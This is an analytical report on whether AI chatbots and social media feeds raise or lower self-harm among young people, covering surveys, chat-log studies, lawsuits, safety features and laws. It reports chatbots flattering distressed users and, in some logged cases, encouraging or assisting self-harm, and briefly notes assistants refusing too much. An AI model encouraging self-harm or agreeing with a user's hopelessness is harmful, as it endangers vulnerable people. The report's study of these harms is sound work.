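McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, and 19.2% said they had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed (*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 2026). That is about 8.2 million people nationwide, 43% of whom asked at least monthly. A similar survey a year earlier found 13.1% (RAND, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots*, 2026). Chatbots now reach about as many young people as professional counselling, which 19.8% had received.

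The question covered ordinary bad days, so most of these conversations probably had nothing to do with self-harm. Use was also much less common among the youngest. The odds of use were 3.65 times as high among people aged 18 to 21 as among those aged 12 to 14.

Young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of asking a chatbot for advice. This suggests many use chatbots alongside professional care. It also means users were probably more distressed than non-users to begin with, so a simple comparison of the two groups would make chatbots look harmful even if they had no effect.

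OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The company gave no separate figure for young people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the share had not changed, about 1.35 million people a week would be having such conversations. Some of them would be counted in more than one week, so the weekly figures cannot be added together.

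OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement greatly change estimates of something this rare. If its software wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would make up two-thirds of the 0.15% of users flagged. The software must also miss some people who only hint at what they are thinking.

Even an exact count would not establish cause, because it would not show how these people would have felt without ChatGPT. A far larger share of crisis line callers are suicidal, but that is not evidence that crisis lines make people suicidal. Any product with 900 million users will have many who are thinking about suicide. In the American model by Shaman and colleagues, about 5% of the population was doing so at any one time.

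### What a private conversation changes

Most of the ways dangerous acts spread require other people. A teenager talking to a chat assistant has no peers to impress, no count of likes, no post for others to repeat and usually no celebrity or schoolmate to identify with. If the conversation goes badly, few others will imitate what happened unless the user tells friends or the story reaches the news, where the usual risks of reporting on suicide apply.

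But an assistant can make self-harm seem normal. Developers train assistants partly on what people like to hear, and an assistant that agrees too readily may accept a user's view that things are hopeless. Nobody else is in a private chat to object, as someone might in a group of friends. An assistant can also supply dangerous details.

A chat assistant can also give similar answers to many people, so a fault in one widely used model could affect vulnerable users in hundreds of towns in the same week. These users would never have heard of one another, and investigators who look for suicides close together in place would probably not notice a connection. The number of people hurt could rise without contagion in the usual sense, since the users would not be copying one another.

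The same reach could also do good. Helplines and community programmes train members of the public as "gatekeepers", who ask a person directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. Saltz and Leibowicz report a suggestion that assistants might fill this role. Assistants are available at any hour, and someone who avoids helplines for fear of the police or an involuntary hospital stay may still be willing to message an assistant.

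Privacy makes it easier to admit to suicidal thoughts, but it also means that people who could come and sit with the person don't find out. McBain and colleagues found that 63% of young people who had asked chatbots for mental-health advice had told nobody. A human gatekeeper can stay until someone else arrives, while an assistant mostly depends on the user to call for help. OpenAI now lets users name a trusted contact, however, whom it can alert after trained staff have reviewed a conversation.

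### Chat logs from people who say they were harmed

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of what assistants say to people in real distress. It covers 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who had developed delusions, such as believing that a chatbot was conscious or that they had discovered a revolutionary theory. An AI model labelled the messages. Two researchers then checked all 81 user messages it had labelled as suicidal and confirmed 69.

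After these 69 messages, the chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings 66% of the time, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time. In 9.9% of cases they encouraged self-harm or helped with it.

That last figure is a share of the 69 suicidal messages, not of everything the chatbots wrote, and amounts to about seven cases. The researchers did not check every chatbot reply by hand, so a few labelling errors could change the figure noticeably. The messages also came from at most 19 people, and one person in a long crisis may have sent many of them.

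How participants were selected matters even more. Moore and colleagues advertised for people willing to share conversations in which a chatbot might have caused harm. They also received logs from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them, and journalists referred some participants. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Someone an assistant had talked out of self-harm would have had little reason to volunteer. The study is also not one of young people, since only four participants gave their ages, and all four were between 30 and 55.

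The 9.9% figure therefore doesn't indicate what an assistant would tell a typical teenager. The logs do show that assistants have encouraged self-harm in ordinary use, not only when researchers tried to provoke them. They also cover far longer relationships than the tests with simulated users. Some participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. Attachment may have kept people talking, or it may simply be more likely to form in long conversations. OpenAI has listed long conversations among the situations where its safeguards needed strengthening.

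*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 written reports that the Human Line Project gathered through a form on its website. About half came from the people affected and the rest mostly from relatives and partners. A pair of raters with clinical experience coded each report. Eleven reports mentioned suicidal thoughts and four described a death by suicide. The median age was 35, and only 13 reports concerned someone under 18.

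Nobody verified the accounts or checked the diagnoses. The two studies are not fully independent, because both drew on the Human Line Project and may include some of the same people. Morrin and colleagues describe their work as detecting an early signal and say it cannot show how common such harm is or what caused it. The published cases of injuries from challenges have the same limits.

The timing of the reported harm deserves a follow-up. In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o far too ready to flatter and agree. GPT-4o was the model behind most of these conversations in Moore and colleagues' logs, so the timing is consistent with a fault in a shared model. But the form only opened in August 2025, people may be more likely to report recent events, and more people were using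 chatbots every month. ChatGPT also began to remember earlier chats that April, so the flattery was not the only change.

### What families allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025. His family sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information that helped him act on suicidal thoughts. He had first used it for homework and later talked to it about his mental health, according to Fortune (2025). He mentioned suicide 213 times in the conversations, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as related to self-harm. ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

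OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that people close to him had ignored his requests for help. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the reply "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to blame everyone else, including Adam, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

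Many of these statements could be true at once. An assistant can refer someone to help 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. The 1,275 mentions show little by themselves, because a reply that urges someone to stay alive may also mention suicide. A long history of suicidal thoughts does not rule out an effect from ChatGPT, since most of the research on contagion finds that outside influences most affect people who are already at risk.

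Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged in a lawsuit that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death (Associated Press, 2026). Screenshots filed with the lawsuit show the chatbot asking him whether he had been considering suicide, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. A gatekeeper trained in suicide prevention would ask the same question but then bring in another person. The two sides settled in January 2026 and said in a joint statement that Character.AI had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on safety for teenagers, according to ABC 17 News.

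*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints against the company in two days of October 2026, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that helped bring it.

A death leads to a lawsuit only if relatives find the conversations, believe they mattered and find a lawyer who agrees. When an assistant helps a teenager through a bad night, the parents have no reason to sue and probably never hear about it. OpenAI says initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but any document written by one side of a dispute, including OpenAI's own replies, is likely to be selective.

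Counting cases does not help much either, because some users would die by suicide whatever assistants did. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 746,000 suicides worldwide in 2021. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users died by suicide at the average worldwide rate, about 85,000 of them would do so each year, even if ChatGPT had no influence on anyone. Many of those people would have mentioned their distress to ChatGPT, but neither transcripts nor inquests can show how many deaths among users would have happened without it.

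### Evidence of benefit

In the American survey, 92% of the young people who had asked chatbots for mental-health advice called it somewhat or very helpful. RAND cautions that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter. A teenager might also find a conversation helpful even though it delayed a more useful one with a parent. Still, young people can tell whether they feel calmer, and a rating this high would be surprising if most of them came away feeling worse.

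The largest study of real conversations, *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), examined Ash, a chatbot designed for mental-health support. It used a random sample of 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

An AI judge read each conversation four times and flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash's separate warning software, which shows users a banner with crisis resources, had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the remaining 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of those 80, the chatbot itself had given crisis resources. The other three all concerned self-injury without suicidal intent.

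Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 flagged conversations, but many of the 800 may have been false alarms. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the warning software had missed, the failure rate was nearly 4%.

The researchers also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations to look for cases the judge had missed. The clinicians found six in which the user was at risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The researchers conclude that failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations, but that figure is low mainly because 99% of the conversations involved no such risk. Six successes out of six would not be very surprising even if Ash failed a third of at-risk users. The review of the 80 cases is better evidence that Ash usually does what its makers intend.

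The study did not track what happened to users after their conversations, which matters because one of the three conversations it counted as failures may have been among the more useful in the sample. Ash gave that user no crisis resources, but the user left feedback saying that the urge to self-injure had gone after talking to it.

Trials of therapy chatbots do measure how people feel afterwards. Moore and colleagues describe one that randomly assigned American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders to an AI chatbot or a waiting list. Symptoms fell significantly more in the chatbot group. Stamatis and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis that also found reductions in depression and distress, though given its date, it mostly reflects older and simpler systems than today's assistants.

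These results make it plausible that a well-designed chatbot could reduce self-harm, since depression is a major risk factor for it. But people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which can exaggerate a treatment's apparent effect, and a fall in average symptoms may not include the people in most danger. Purpose-built chatbots in trials also differ from the general assistants and companion apps that teenagers already have on their phones.

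### How harm and benefit could cancel out

Whether assistants raise or lower self-harm overall depends on how often they give good and bad replies and how much each kind of reply changes what people do. The chat logs provide a little evidence about how often each kind occurs and almost none about its effect on behavior.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 young people tell an assistant they are thinking of hurting themselves, and that 100 of them would do so without the conversation. Suppose also that a reply that encourages self-harm doubles a person's risk, a supportive reply cuts it by a fifth, and other replies make no difference. If 10% get encouragement and 60% get support, 98 people hurt themselves, an amplification of 0.98. If support cuts the risk by only a tenth, 104 do, and the assistant does more harm than good.

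Making encouragement rarer changes the result more clearly. If only 1% of the young people receive it and 60% still get support, the number falls to 89 or 95, depending on how much the support helps. So a few dangerous replies can cancel out the benefit of many good ones.

### Why national rates cannot settle it

The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose from 6.8 per 100,000 in 2007 to 11.0 in 2021, according to the CDC. The rate among 15- to 24-year-olds fell by about a tenth in 2022. Nonfatal self-harm is far more common. In the CDC's 2023 survey of high-school students, 20% said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and about 9% said they had attempted it.

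ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it explains neither the long rise nor the fall that followed. Whatever caused those changes may still be affecting the rate. The 988 crisis line also opened in July 2022, and schools were returning to normal after the pandemic. If the rate kept falling, that alone wouldn't show whether assistants had helped lower it or had slowed its fall.

Any effect of chat assistants on youth suicide could be hard to detect in national totals because the numbers are small, a problem that also complicated the dispute over *13 Reasons Why*. About 1,400 Americans aged 10 to 17 died by suicide each year in the mid-2010s. If a fifth of these deaths were among young people who confide in assistants, and assistants raised or lowered those users' risk by 10%, the yearly total would change by 28, which is less than the usual chance variation of about 37. Harm to some teenagers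 could also offset benefit to others and leave the rate unchanged.

### Studies that could answer the question

A trial could compare two responses that clinicians already consider acceptable, such as giving a helpline number straight away or staying in the conversation until the user has contacted someone. A company would randomly assign consenting users to one of them after they first mentioned self-harm, and researchers would ask them about injuries over the next few months. If 30% would otherwise hurt themselves, about 3,500 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 27%. ChatGPT probably has enough users who mention self-harm to fill the trial even if few agreed. Teenagers would need extra protection and usually a parent's consent.

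This would show which response is better, but not whether either is better than having no assistant. To test that, researchers could offer a carefully tested assistant to a randomly chosen half of the teenagers waiting for counselling, with human support available to everyone. Some of the others would use ChatGPT anyway, so the trial would measure the effect of the extra access. The results would apply more to a tested assistant than to the companion apps that did so badly with simulated teenagers.

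Researchers could run a cheaper test when a company updates an existing model. If the company chose at random which regions got the update first, researchers could compare hospital visits for self-harm between regions that had the new version and those still waiting for it. They would need to know exactly when each region switched, and the effect would have to be large to show up.

For rarer and slower harms, Morrin and colleagues call for studies that follow people forward in time, and Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymous records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. A study that follows young people should measure how distressed they are before they start confiding in an assistant. It should also record those who came through a crisis after talking to one, since they are missing from the lawsuits and support-group reports.

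## Which changes to feeds and assistants reduce the danger?

Platforms and AI companies have tried many measures to keep dangerous material away from young people, and some clearly change what people see. Tests of these measures have mostly counted videos, answers or working features. They have not counted injuries, so they don't show whether reducing exposure has prevented any.

### Removing and down-ranking videos

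A platform can delete a video, hide it from minors, or leave it up but recommend it less. Under its *Child safety policy*, YouTube may age-restrict videos of adults doing dangerous things that viewers could easily imitate. Under its *Harmful or dangerous content policy*, it may also restrict a video of a dangerous act instead of removing it if the video explains the risks. According to Meta's *Helping Teens See Age-Appropriate Content*, Meta removes some posts for everyone and applies a stricter standard to what it recommends.

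The longer a viewer watches distressing videos relative to others, the more of them a platform needs to hold back. In the simplified feedback rule given earlier, a girl watches distressing videos *w* times as long as others, and their share of her feed grows each day. If the platform shows only a fraction *d* of the distressing videos it would otherwise recommend, *w* × *d* replaces *w* in the rule. Their share shrinks if *w* × *d* is below 1 and keeps growing if it is above 1.

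A platform can hold back just over half of these videos and protect someone who watches them twice as long as others. The lingering accounts in Jamie and colleagues' TikTok audit watched them about four and a half times as long, so the platform would have to hold back almost four-fifths. A filter that protects most viewers can therefore fail the few who linger most. Cuts of roughly four-fifths are possible, since harmful videos fell by more than three-quarters in two test accounts' feeds after the 2025 crackdown in China.

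### Britain before and after its new rules

In July 2025, rules took effect in the United Kingdom that require platforms to protect children from content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Just before then, the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in memory of Molly Russell, commissioned a survey of 1,897 teenagers aged 13 to 17. A second survey, in April and May 2026, covered 1,825 teenagers at 21 schools. The foundation's *Children's exposure to suicide, self-harm, and eating disorder content on social media* (2026) compares what the two groups had seen in the week before each survey.

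| Content | 2025 | 2026 | Significant fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the types below | 37% | 34% | No |
| Makes suicidal thoughts seem normal or appealing | 9% | 7% | Yes |
| Encourages suicide | 5% | 5% | No |
| Shows self-harm | 15% | 11% | Yes |
| Makes self-harm seem normal or appealing | 8% | 7% | No |
| Encourages self-harm | 6% | 5% | No |
| Expresses hopelessness or suicidal feelings | 22% | 22% | No |
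| Makes depression seem normal or appealing | 17% | 14% | Yes |
| Encourages eating disorders | 12% | 10% | No |

Six of the eight types of content became less common and none became more common, though the foundation concludes that "disturbingly little has changed". The change in overall exposure was not statistically significant, but it may still be real. Judging by the sample sizes, exposure could have fallen by anything from almost nothing to six percentage points.

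The three significant falls are also less certain than they appear, because the test treats every pupil as independent. Schoolmates share friends and jokes, so their answers may be alike, and an average of 87 pupils per school took part in 2026. If schoolmates' answers had a correlation of just 0.02, and the first survey was similarly clustered, the margins of error would be about 65% wider and only the fall in content that shows self-harm would still be significant.

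Even if the fall were certain, it would not show that the rules caused it. Different research firms ran the two surveys at different times of year. Some platforms may have made changes before the deadline, which would make the rules look less effective. Teenagers' tastes, or the videos people upload, may also have changed everywhere.

Comparing Britain with another country would help with this last problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ireland had no such rules and exposure there rose from 37% to 43% over the same period. Britain's fall of three points would suggest that the rules had prevented about nine points of exposure. If Irish exposure had instead fallen to 31%, Britain would have done worse than expected. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a platform that changes its feed for British teenagers may change it for Irish ones too.

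In *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens' exposure to harmful content?* (2026), the Molly Rose Foundation calls for a conditional ban on personalised recommendations for under-16s and an investigation into TikTok. The foundation campaigns on this issue, so a finding of little change supports its case, although it published the falls alongside the other results.

The regulator's own tracking survey had similar results. Ofcom's *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) reports that 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing or hearing harmful content within a four-week period in late 2025, about the same as before the rules. That measure includes bullying and hateful content, which are much more common than self-harm content, so exposure to self-harm content could have fallen without changing the figure much. Ofcom asked several companies for safer feeds.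 Meta promised to extend Instagram's content settings for teenagers to Facebook, while TikTok and YouTube made no significant new commitments and said their feeds were already safe.

Average exposure also doesn't show which teenagers see the content. In the foundation's 2026 survey, 57% of teenagers with low wellbeing had seen at least one of these types in the past week, compared with 15% of those with high wellbeing. If average exposure falls slightly, exposure among the most vulnerable teenagers may have fallen a lot or not at all.

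### Search blocks and restricted modes

*Broken, Buried, or Missing*, an audit led by Laura Edelson of Northeastern University, tested 86 child-safety features that Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube advertise. According to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*, the tests ran from December 2025 to June 2026 with support from the nonprofit Heat Initiative. To pass, a feature had to work as the company claimed and be something a child would come across.

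Only 35 of 86 child safety features passed testing, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test*. Of the other 51, nine were missing, 34 did not work properly, and eight worked but were too hard to find or set up. TikTok told the university that the company's own review had confirmed its features were working as intended.

Search blocks worked poorly. TikTok is supposed to stop minors from searching for self-harm material, but its search box suggested related terms to a test account registered to a teenager. Many features relied on lists of blocked words, which were unreliable. Daily Sabah reports that Reuters also found gaps in Instagram's search blocks and saw internal documents in which safety staff warned that Meta had not maintained its systems for detecting self-harm content.

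Safe defaults, which no child or parent has to turn on, did better. Instagram makes teenagers' accounts private from the start, and TikTok's version for under-13s lets children watch videos but not comment or send messages.

An earlier test of Instagram's accounts for teenagers had similar results. Of 47 safety tools, eight worked well, nine helped but had limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer existed, according to the BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims*. These counts show that companies' descriptions of their tools are unreliable, but they don't measure how much harmful content teenagers see, and one good default setting may protect more children than ten optional tools.

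The evidence on restricted modes is limited. In May 2026 the campaign group People vs Big Tech opened four TikTok accounts registered to 13-year-olds, turned on Restricted Mode and searched for hashtags about weight loss or depression, then for ones about eating disorders or self-harm. *TikTok's parental controls fail to protect children* reports that the accounts still received harmful search suggestions and videos. The mode therefore lets some harmful material through, but the group had no matching accounts with the mode off, so the test can't show whether it reduces exposure.

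China's Youth Mode kept flagged videos out of test feeds, but many teenagers left it off. Optional protection may become more common elsewhere. LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* (2026) found that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had moved from protective defaults towards tools such as parental controls.

### Telling a feed to stop

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok users can get rid of a topic they no longer want. They trained accounts to receive videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then made copies of each account with the same viewing history. Each copy behaved differently from the others for the next 200 videos, so any large difference between their feeds probably came from their behavior.

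In a first experiment, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the videos shown to accounts that kept watching them, and 16% for accounts that skipped them. Pressing "Not Interested" on each cooking video reduced the share to 4.75%, close to the level for an account with no history, even though these accounts had watched the videos first. But the button is hidden in the share menu or behind a long press on the video, so some users may never find it.

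The researchers then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. In its last phase, some accounts that had been rejecting a topic began watching it again. The topic returned in 11 of the 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped videos, and in five of the 15 for accounts that had pressed the button. This relapse, as Kaplan and colleagues call it, could be a serious problem for a teenager who rejects self-harm videos but lingers on them on a bad day. However, the experiment did not include self-harm, and TikTok may treat that topic differently.

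TikTok also lets users refresh their whole feed, which the experiment did not test. The effect of a refresh may not last long if the user keeps lingering on the same videos, because the feedback loop would start again. A longer-lasting control would store the user's request and keep applying it whatever they watched later.

### Re-ranking by language models

A language model can read descriptions of the videos in a feed and move the harmful ones down. Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, tested this on simulated feeds of 20 YouTube videos. The model compared the videos in pairs, and a video gained a point each time the model picked it as harmful. The system then ranked the videos from fewest points to most.

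A model given a definition of harm improved the order of the videos. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible order) to 1 (the best), the score rose from about 0.87 to 0.95 when a tenth of the videos were harmful, and from about 0.49 to 0.74 when half were. The method also beat two widely used moderation tools, even though it relied on GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

Comparing every pair in both orders takes 380 queries for just 20 videos. Rating each video once would take much less computation, because the platform could reuse the rating for every viewer. Moving a video from third place to eighteenth only delays it for someone who watches all 20. To keep the video out of sight, the platform would have to re-rank the far larger pool from which it picks those 20.

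The largest recent test on real feeds was about political hostility. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 American adults installed a browser extension that could change what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned them to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which used language models to promote constructive posts, add news or, in one version, also demote insults and outrage.

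Over six months, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of different parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, a very small effect. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, and time on X rose by about a third of a minute. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it did not change participants' phone apps.

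These feeds were not designed to remove self-harm videos, so the lack of an effect on well-being does not show that removing such videos would be useless. The small changes in time spent suggest that a platform can alter its ranking without driving users away. The study also shows that outside researchers can run a randomised trial on real feeds, although a trial with teenagers would have to work on their phones.

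### How a written policy becomes a classifier

Assistants also need rules about stunts, and software has to apply those rules to every message. Companies usually use a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. Because it learns from the examples and not from the written rule, companies have to retrain it when they change the rule.

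The models described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) instead read the policy each time they are used. A developer supplies the policy and the content, and the model applies the policy to the content and returns a label with its reasoning. If a new stunt appears, the developer can edit the policy the same day. This could help when injuries happen quickly, as in Hamburg, where eight children were hurt within ten days.

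OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of reasoning is slow and expensive, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. For self-harm, its systems use a fast classifier to pick out relevant material and a slower model to review it. Either step can miss harmful content. If the first catches 95% of it and the second catches 90% of what the first passes on, together they catch about 86%.

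OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced six policies for these models in March. One covers dangerous activities and challenges, but none is specifically about suicide or self-harm. Quire's *Part 1* describes another group's open policy on suicide and self-harm for teenagers.

Promptfoo's *Teen Safety Plugins*, a set of tests for AI systems, includes one with the same "dangerous-content" label as OpenAI's policy, though that policy may differ in its details. Under Promptfoo's test, a system should not encourage dangerous challenges, risky stunts or unsafe experiments, or give steps, tool lists or troubleshooting for risky procedures at home. It can warn about injuries, suggest safer alternatives, offer general education, and direct the user to a trusted adult or urgent medical care. Unlike a ban on the whole subject, a rule like this would let an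 assistant help a teenager whose friend is already hurt.

Each policy in OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* comes with a matching set of test examples. OpenAI tells developers to run these before they release a change to the policy's wording, to measure its effect. The tests should catch a careless edit, but they cannot show how well the policy handles slang or stunts that appeared after the examples were written. The classifier only labels content, and developers decide whether to block it, show a warning or send it to a person. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point.

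### Age prediction, parental controls and alerts

OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint calls for industry-wide protections, and the company's *Usage policies* prohibit using its services for "dangerous challenges for minors". OpenAI has to work out which ChatGPT users are minors before it can apply stricter rules to them. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), ChatGPT gives users the under-18 version when their age is uncertain, which protects more teenagers but restricts some adults.

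OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) says that the under-18 version has stronger safeguards around self-harm and risky viral challenges, but gives no error rates for age prediction and no results for the safeguards. SAFE-Teen provides independent evidence that such measures can help, as a prompt written for teenage users sharply reduced some kinds of failure but not others.

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's if the teenager agrees. They can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and OpenAI may notify them if it detects signs of possible self-harm. An alert could bring in someone able to sit with the teenager. But the teenagers most afraid of a parent's reaction are probably the least likely to link accounts, and an alert could make things worse if the parent is part of the problem.

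Other companies have set different limits. In late 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. Roblox, a games platform, told Ofcom it would let parents switch off direct chat for under-16s. This is mainly meant to protect children from strangers, but it would also stop one child from daring another in a private message.

### What protection can cost

A filter that removes everything about self-harm would also remove stories of coping and posts that some young people find comforting. Oak and colleagues warn that language models could similarly suppress minority views. Even experts find it hard to separate helpful content from harmful content. In its survey, the Molly Rose Foundation classes content about recovery from suicidal feelings as lower risk, because it can help in some contexts but may add to the harm when a teenager sees it alongside more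 dangerous material.

Assistants can also refuse too much, and a company may count a wrongful refusal as a successful block unless it measures such refusals separately.

Most of these protections require more information about young people. Age prediction draws on how they use a service, and a parental alert reveals something they may have told nobody else. Sending posts to an outside company's language model creates another privacy risk. Oak and colleagues suggest platforms could avoid it by running open models on their own computers.

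Teenagers may also move to a less protected app. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 teenagers each see ten harmful videos a month on one app, and a new filter cuts this to two. If 100 of them leave for an app where they each see 50, the total still falls from 10,000 to 6,800, but injuries could rise if those 100 are the most vulnerable.

Banning young people from an app might push more of them elsewhere, or might fail to keep them off it. The Molly Rose Foundation says that at least 60% of Australian under-16s still use platforms their country has banned them from. The foundation opposes a similar ban in Britain, partly because it fears that platforms would no longer have to make their feeds safe for the children who stayed.

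### From fewer views to fewer injuries

A rough calculation shows what reducing exposure might achieve. In the English survey discussed earlier, about 22.5% of students had seen self-harm content through a feed or suggestion in the past month. Suppose a measure cut that share by a quarter, close to the fall in content showing self-harm between the two British surveys. The number of students who hurt themselves would fall by about 4.6% if seeing such content doubles a student's risk of self-harm, and by about 1.1% if it raises the risk by only a fifth.

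Both figures assume that the content causes harm on average, which nobody has established, and that the filter works equally well for everyone. The benefit would be smaller if the filter mainly protected teenagers who would have scrolled past the content anyway, and larger if it reached those who linger on it. A platform could find out which group it had helped by reporting exposure separately for the accounts that used to receive the most of this content.

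## What do laws and courts require of platforms and AI companies?

### Laws that name self-harm or stunts

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* puts content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide or self-injury in its strictest class for children, along with pornography and eating-disorder content. It puts dangerous challenges in a second class. Part 3 defines these as challenges or stunts "highly likely to result in serious injury" to the person who does them or to someone else.

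Platforms must have systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering the first class, which includes videos that encourage self-harm. A platform that allows such content for adults must use a highly effective age check. For stunts, a platform only has to protect the age groups it judges to be at risk, so it could let 17-year-olds see a stunt video that it hides from 13-year-olds. Ofcom notes that some content, such as online challenges, can belong to more than one class. A challenge to injure oneself would presumably come under the stricter rule.

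Whether a challenge counts as a stunt depends on how likely it is to cause serious injury, so one that usually ends harmlessly but occasionally kills might not qualify. The Act also has an open-ended class for content that carries a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children, and this class might cover such challenges.

Other governments have drawn the lines in different places.

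| Rules | Suicide and self-harm | Stunts and unsafe imitation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Online Safety Act | Keep it from all children | Keep it from age groups at risk | Children's duties in force since July 2025 |
| China, regulations on minors online | Ban content that induces it | Show a warning first, keep it out of prominent places, do not push it to minors | In force since January 2024 |
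| EU, guidelines on minors | Reduce exposure through feeds | Reduce exposure through feeds | Published July 2025, not binding |
| California, companion-chatbot law | Have a procedure to prevent it and refer users to crisis services | Not mentioned | In force since January 2026 |
| Australia, minimum-age law | No rule on content | No rule on content | In force since December 2025 |

China's regulations address imitation most directly, because they cover content that may lead minors to copy unsafe acts. A stunt video could count even if the performer is a trained adult who comes to no harm. In December 2025, the country's internet regulator also proposed rules for human-like chatbots. These would require a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly threatens suicide or self-harm, and require the company to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

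The EU's Digital Services Act legally requires platforms to keep minors safe, and the EU's guidelines offer advice on how to do so. They advise platforms to base recommendations more on what young users say they want to see and less on how they behave, and to avoid repeatedly showing them harmful content. A platform that followed this advice would weaken the feedback loop between what young users watch and what it recommends to them.

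California's law covers conversations with chatbots but not social media feeds, and people injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, companies must report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more distressed people are using a product or because its software detects them better, so it doesn't measure whether anyone is safer.

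Australia's law requires large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. It does not regulate what anyone sees, so a 14-year-old without an account can still watch public videos where a site allows it. The ban does not apply to general chat assistants. The British government has announced its own ban for under-16s.

### Is a recommendation the platform's own act?

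In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, so a platform is generally not liable for hosting a dangerous video that a user posts. Courts disagree about whether the same protection applies when the platform's software picks that video and shows it to a child who did not ask for it.

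Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after attempting a choking challenge. Her mother sued TikTok, alleging that the company knew about the challenge and that its recommender system had shown Nylah a video of it. A trial court dismissed the suit under Section 230, but a federal appeals court in Philadelphia revived most of it. Judge Shwartz wrote in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024) that Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech. The Supreme Court had recently found that a feed compiled according to a platform's editorial judgements is the platform's own expression, which the First Amendment protects. Shwartz concluded that if the feed is TikTok's speech under the First Amendment, it is also TikTok's speech under Section 230, so Section 230 does not protect the company.

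The ruling has limits. Shwartz said TikTok might have looked more like a store of other people's videos if Nylah had found the video by searching. The Supreme Court had left open how the law treats feeds that respond only to what users do, and TikTok conceded that the feed described in the lawsuit was not of this kind. Another platform might not concede this, since audits have found that an account's viewing history largely determines what it is shown. The court decided only that the suit could continue. Judges at that stage assume the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling is not evidence that the video caused Nylah's death.

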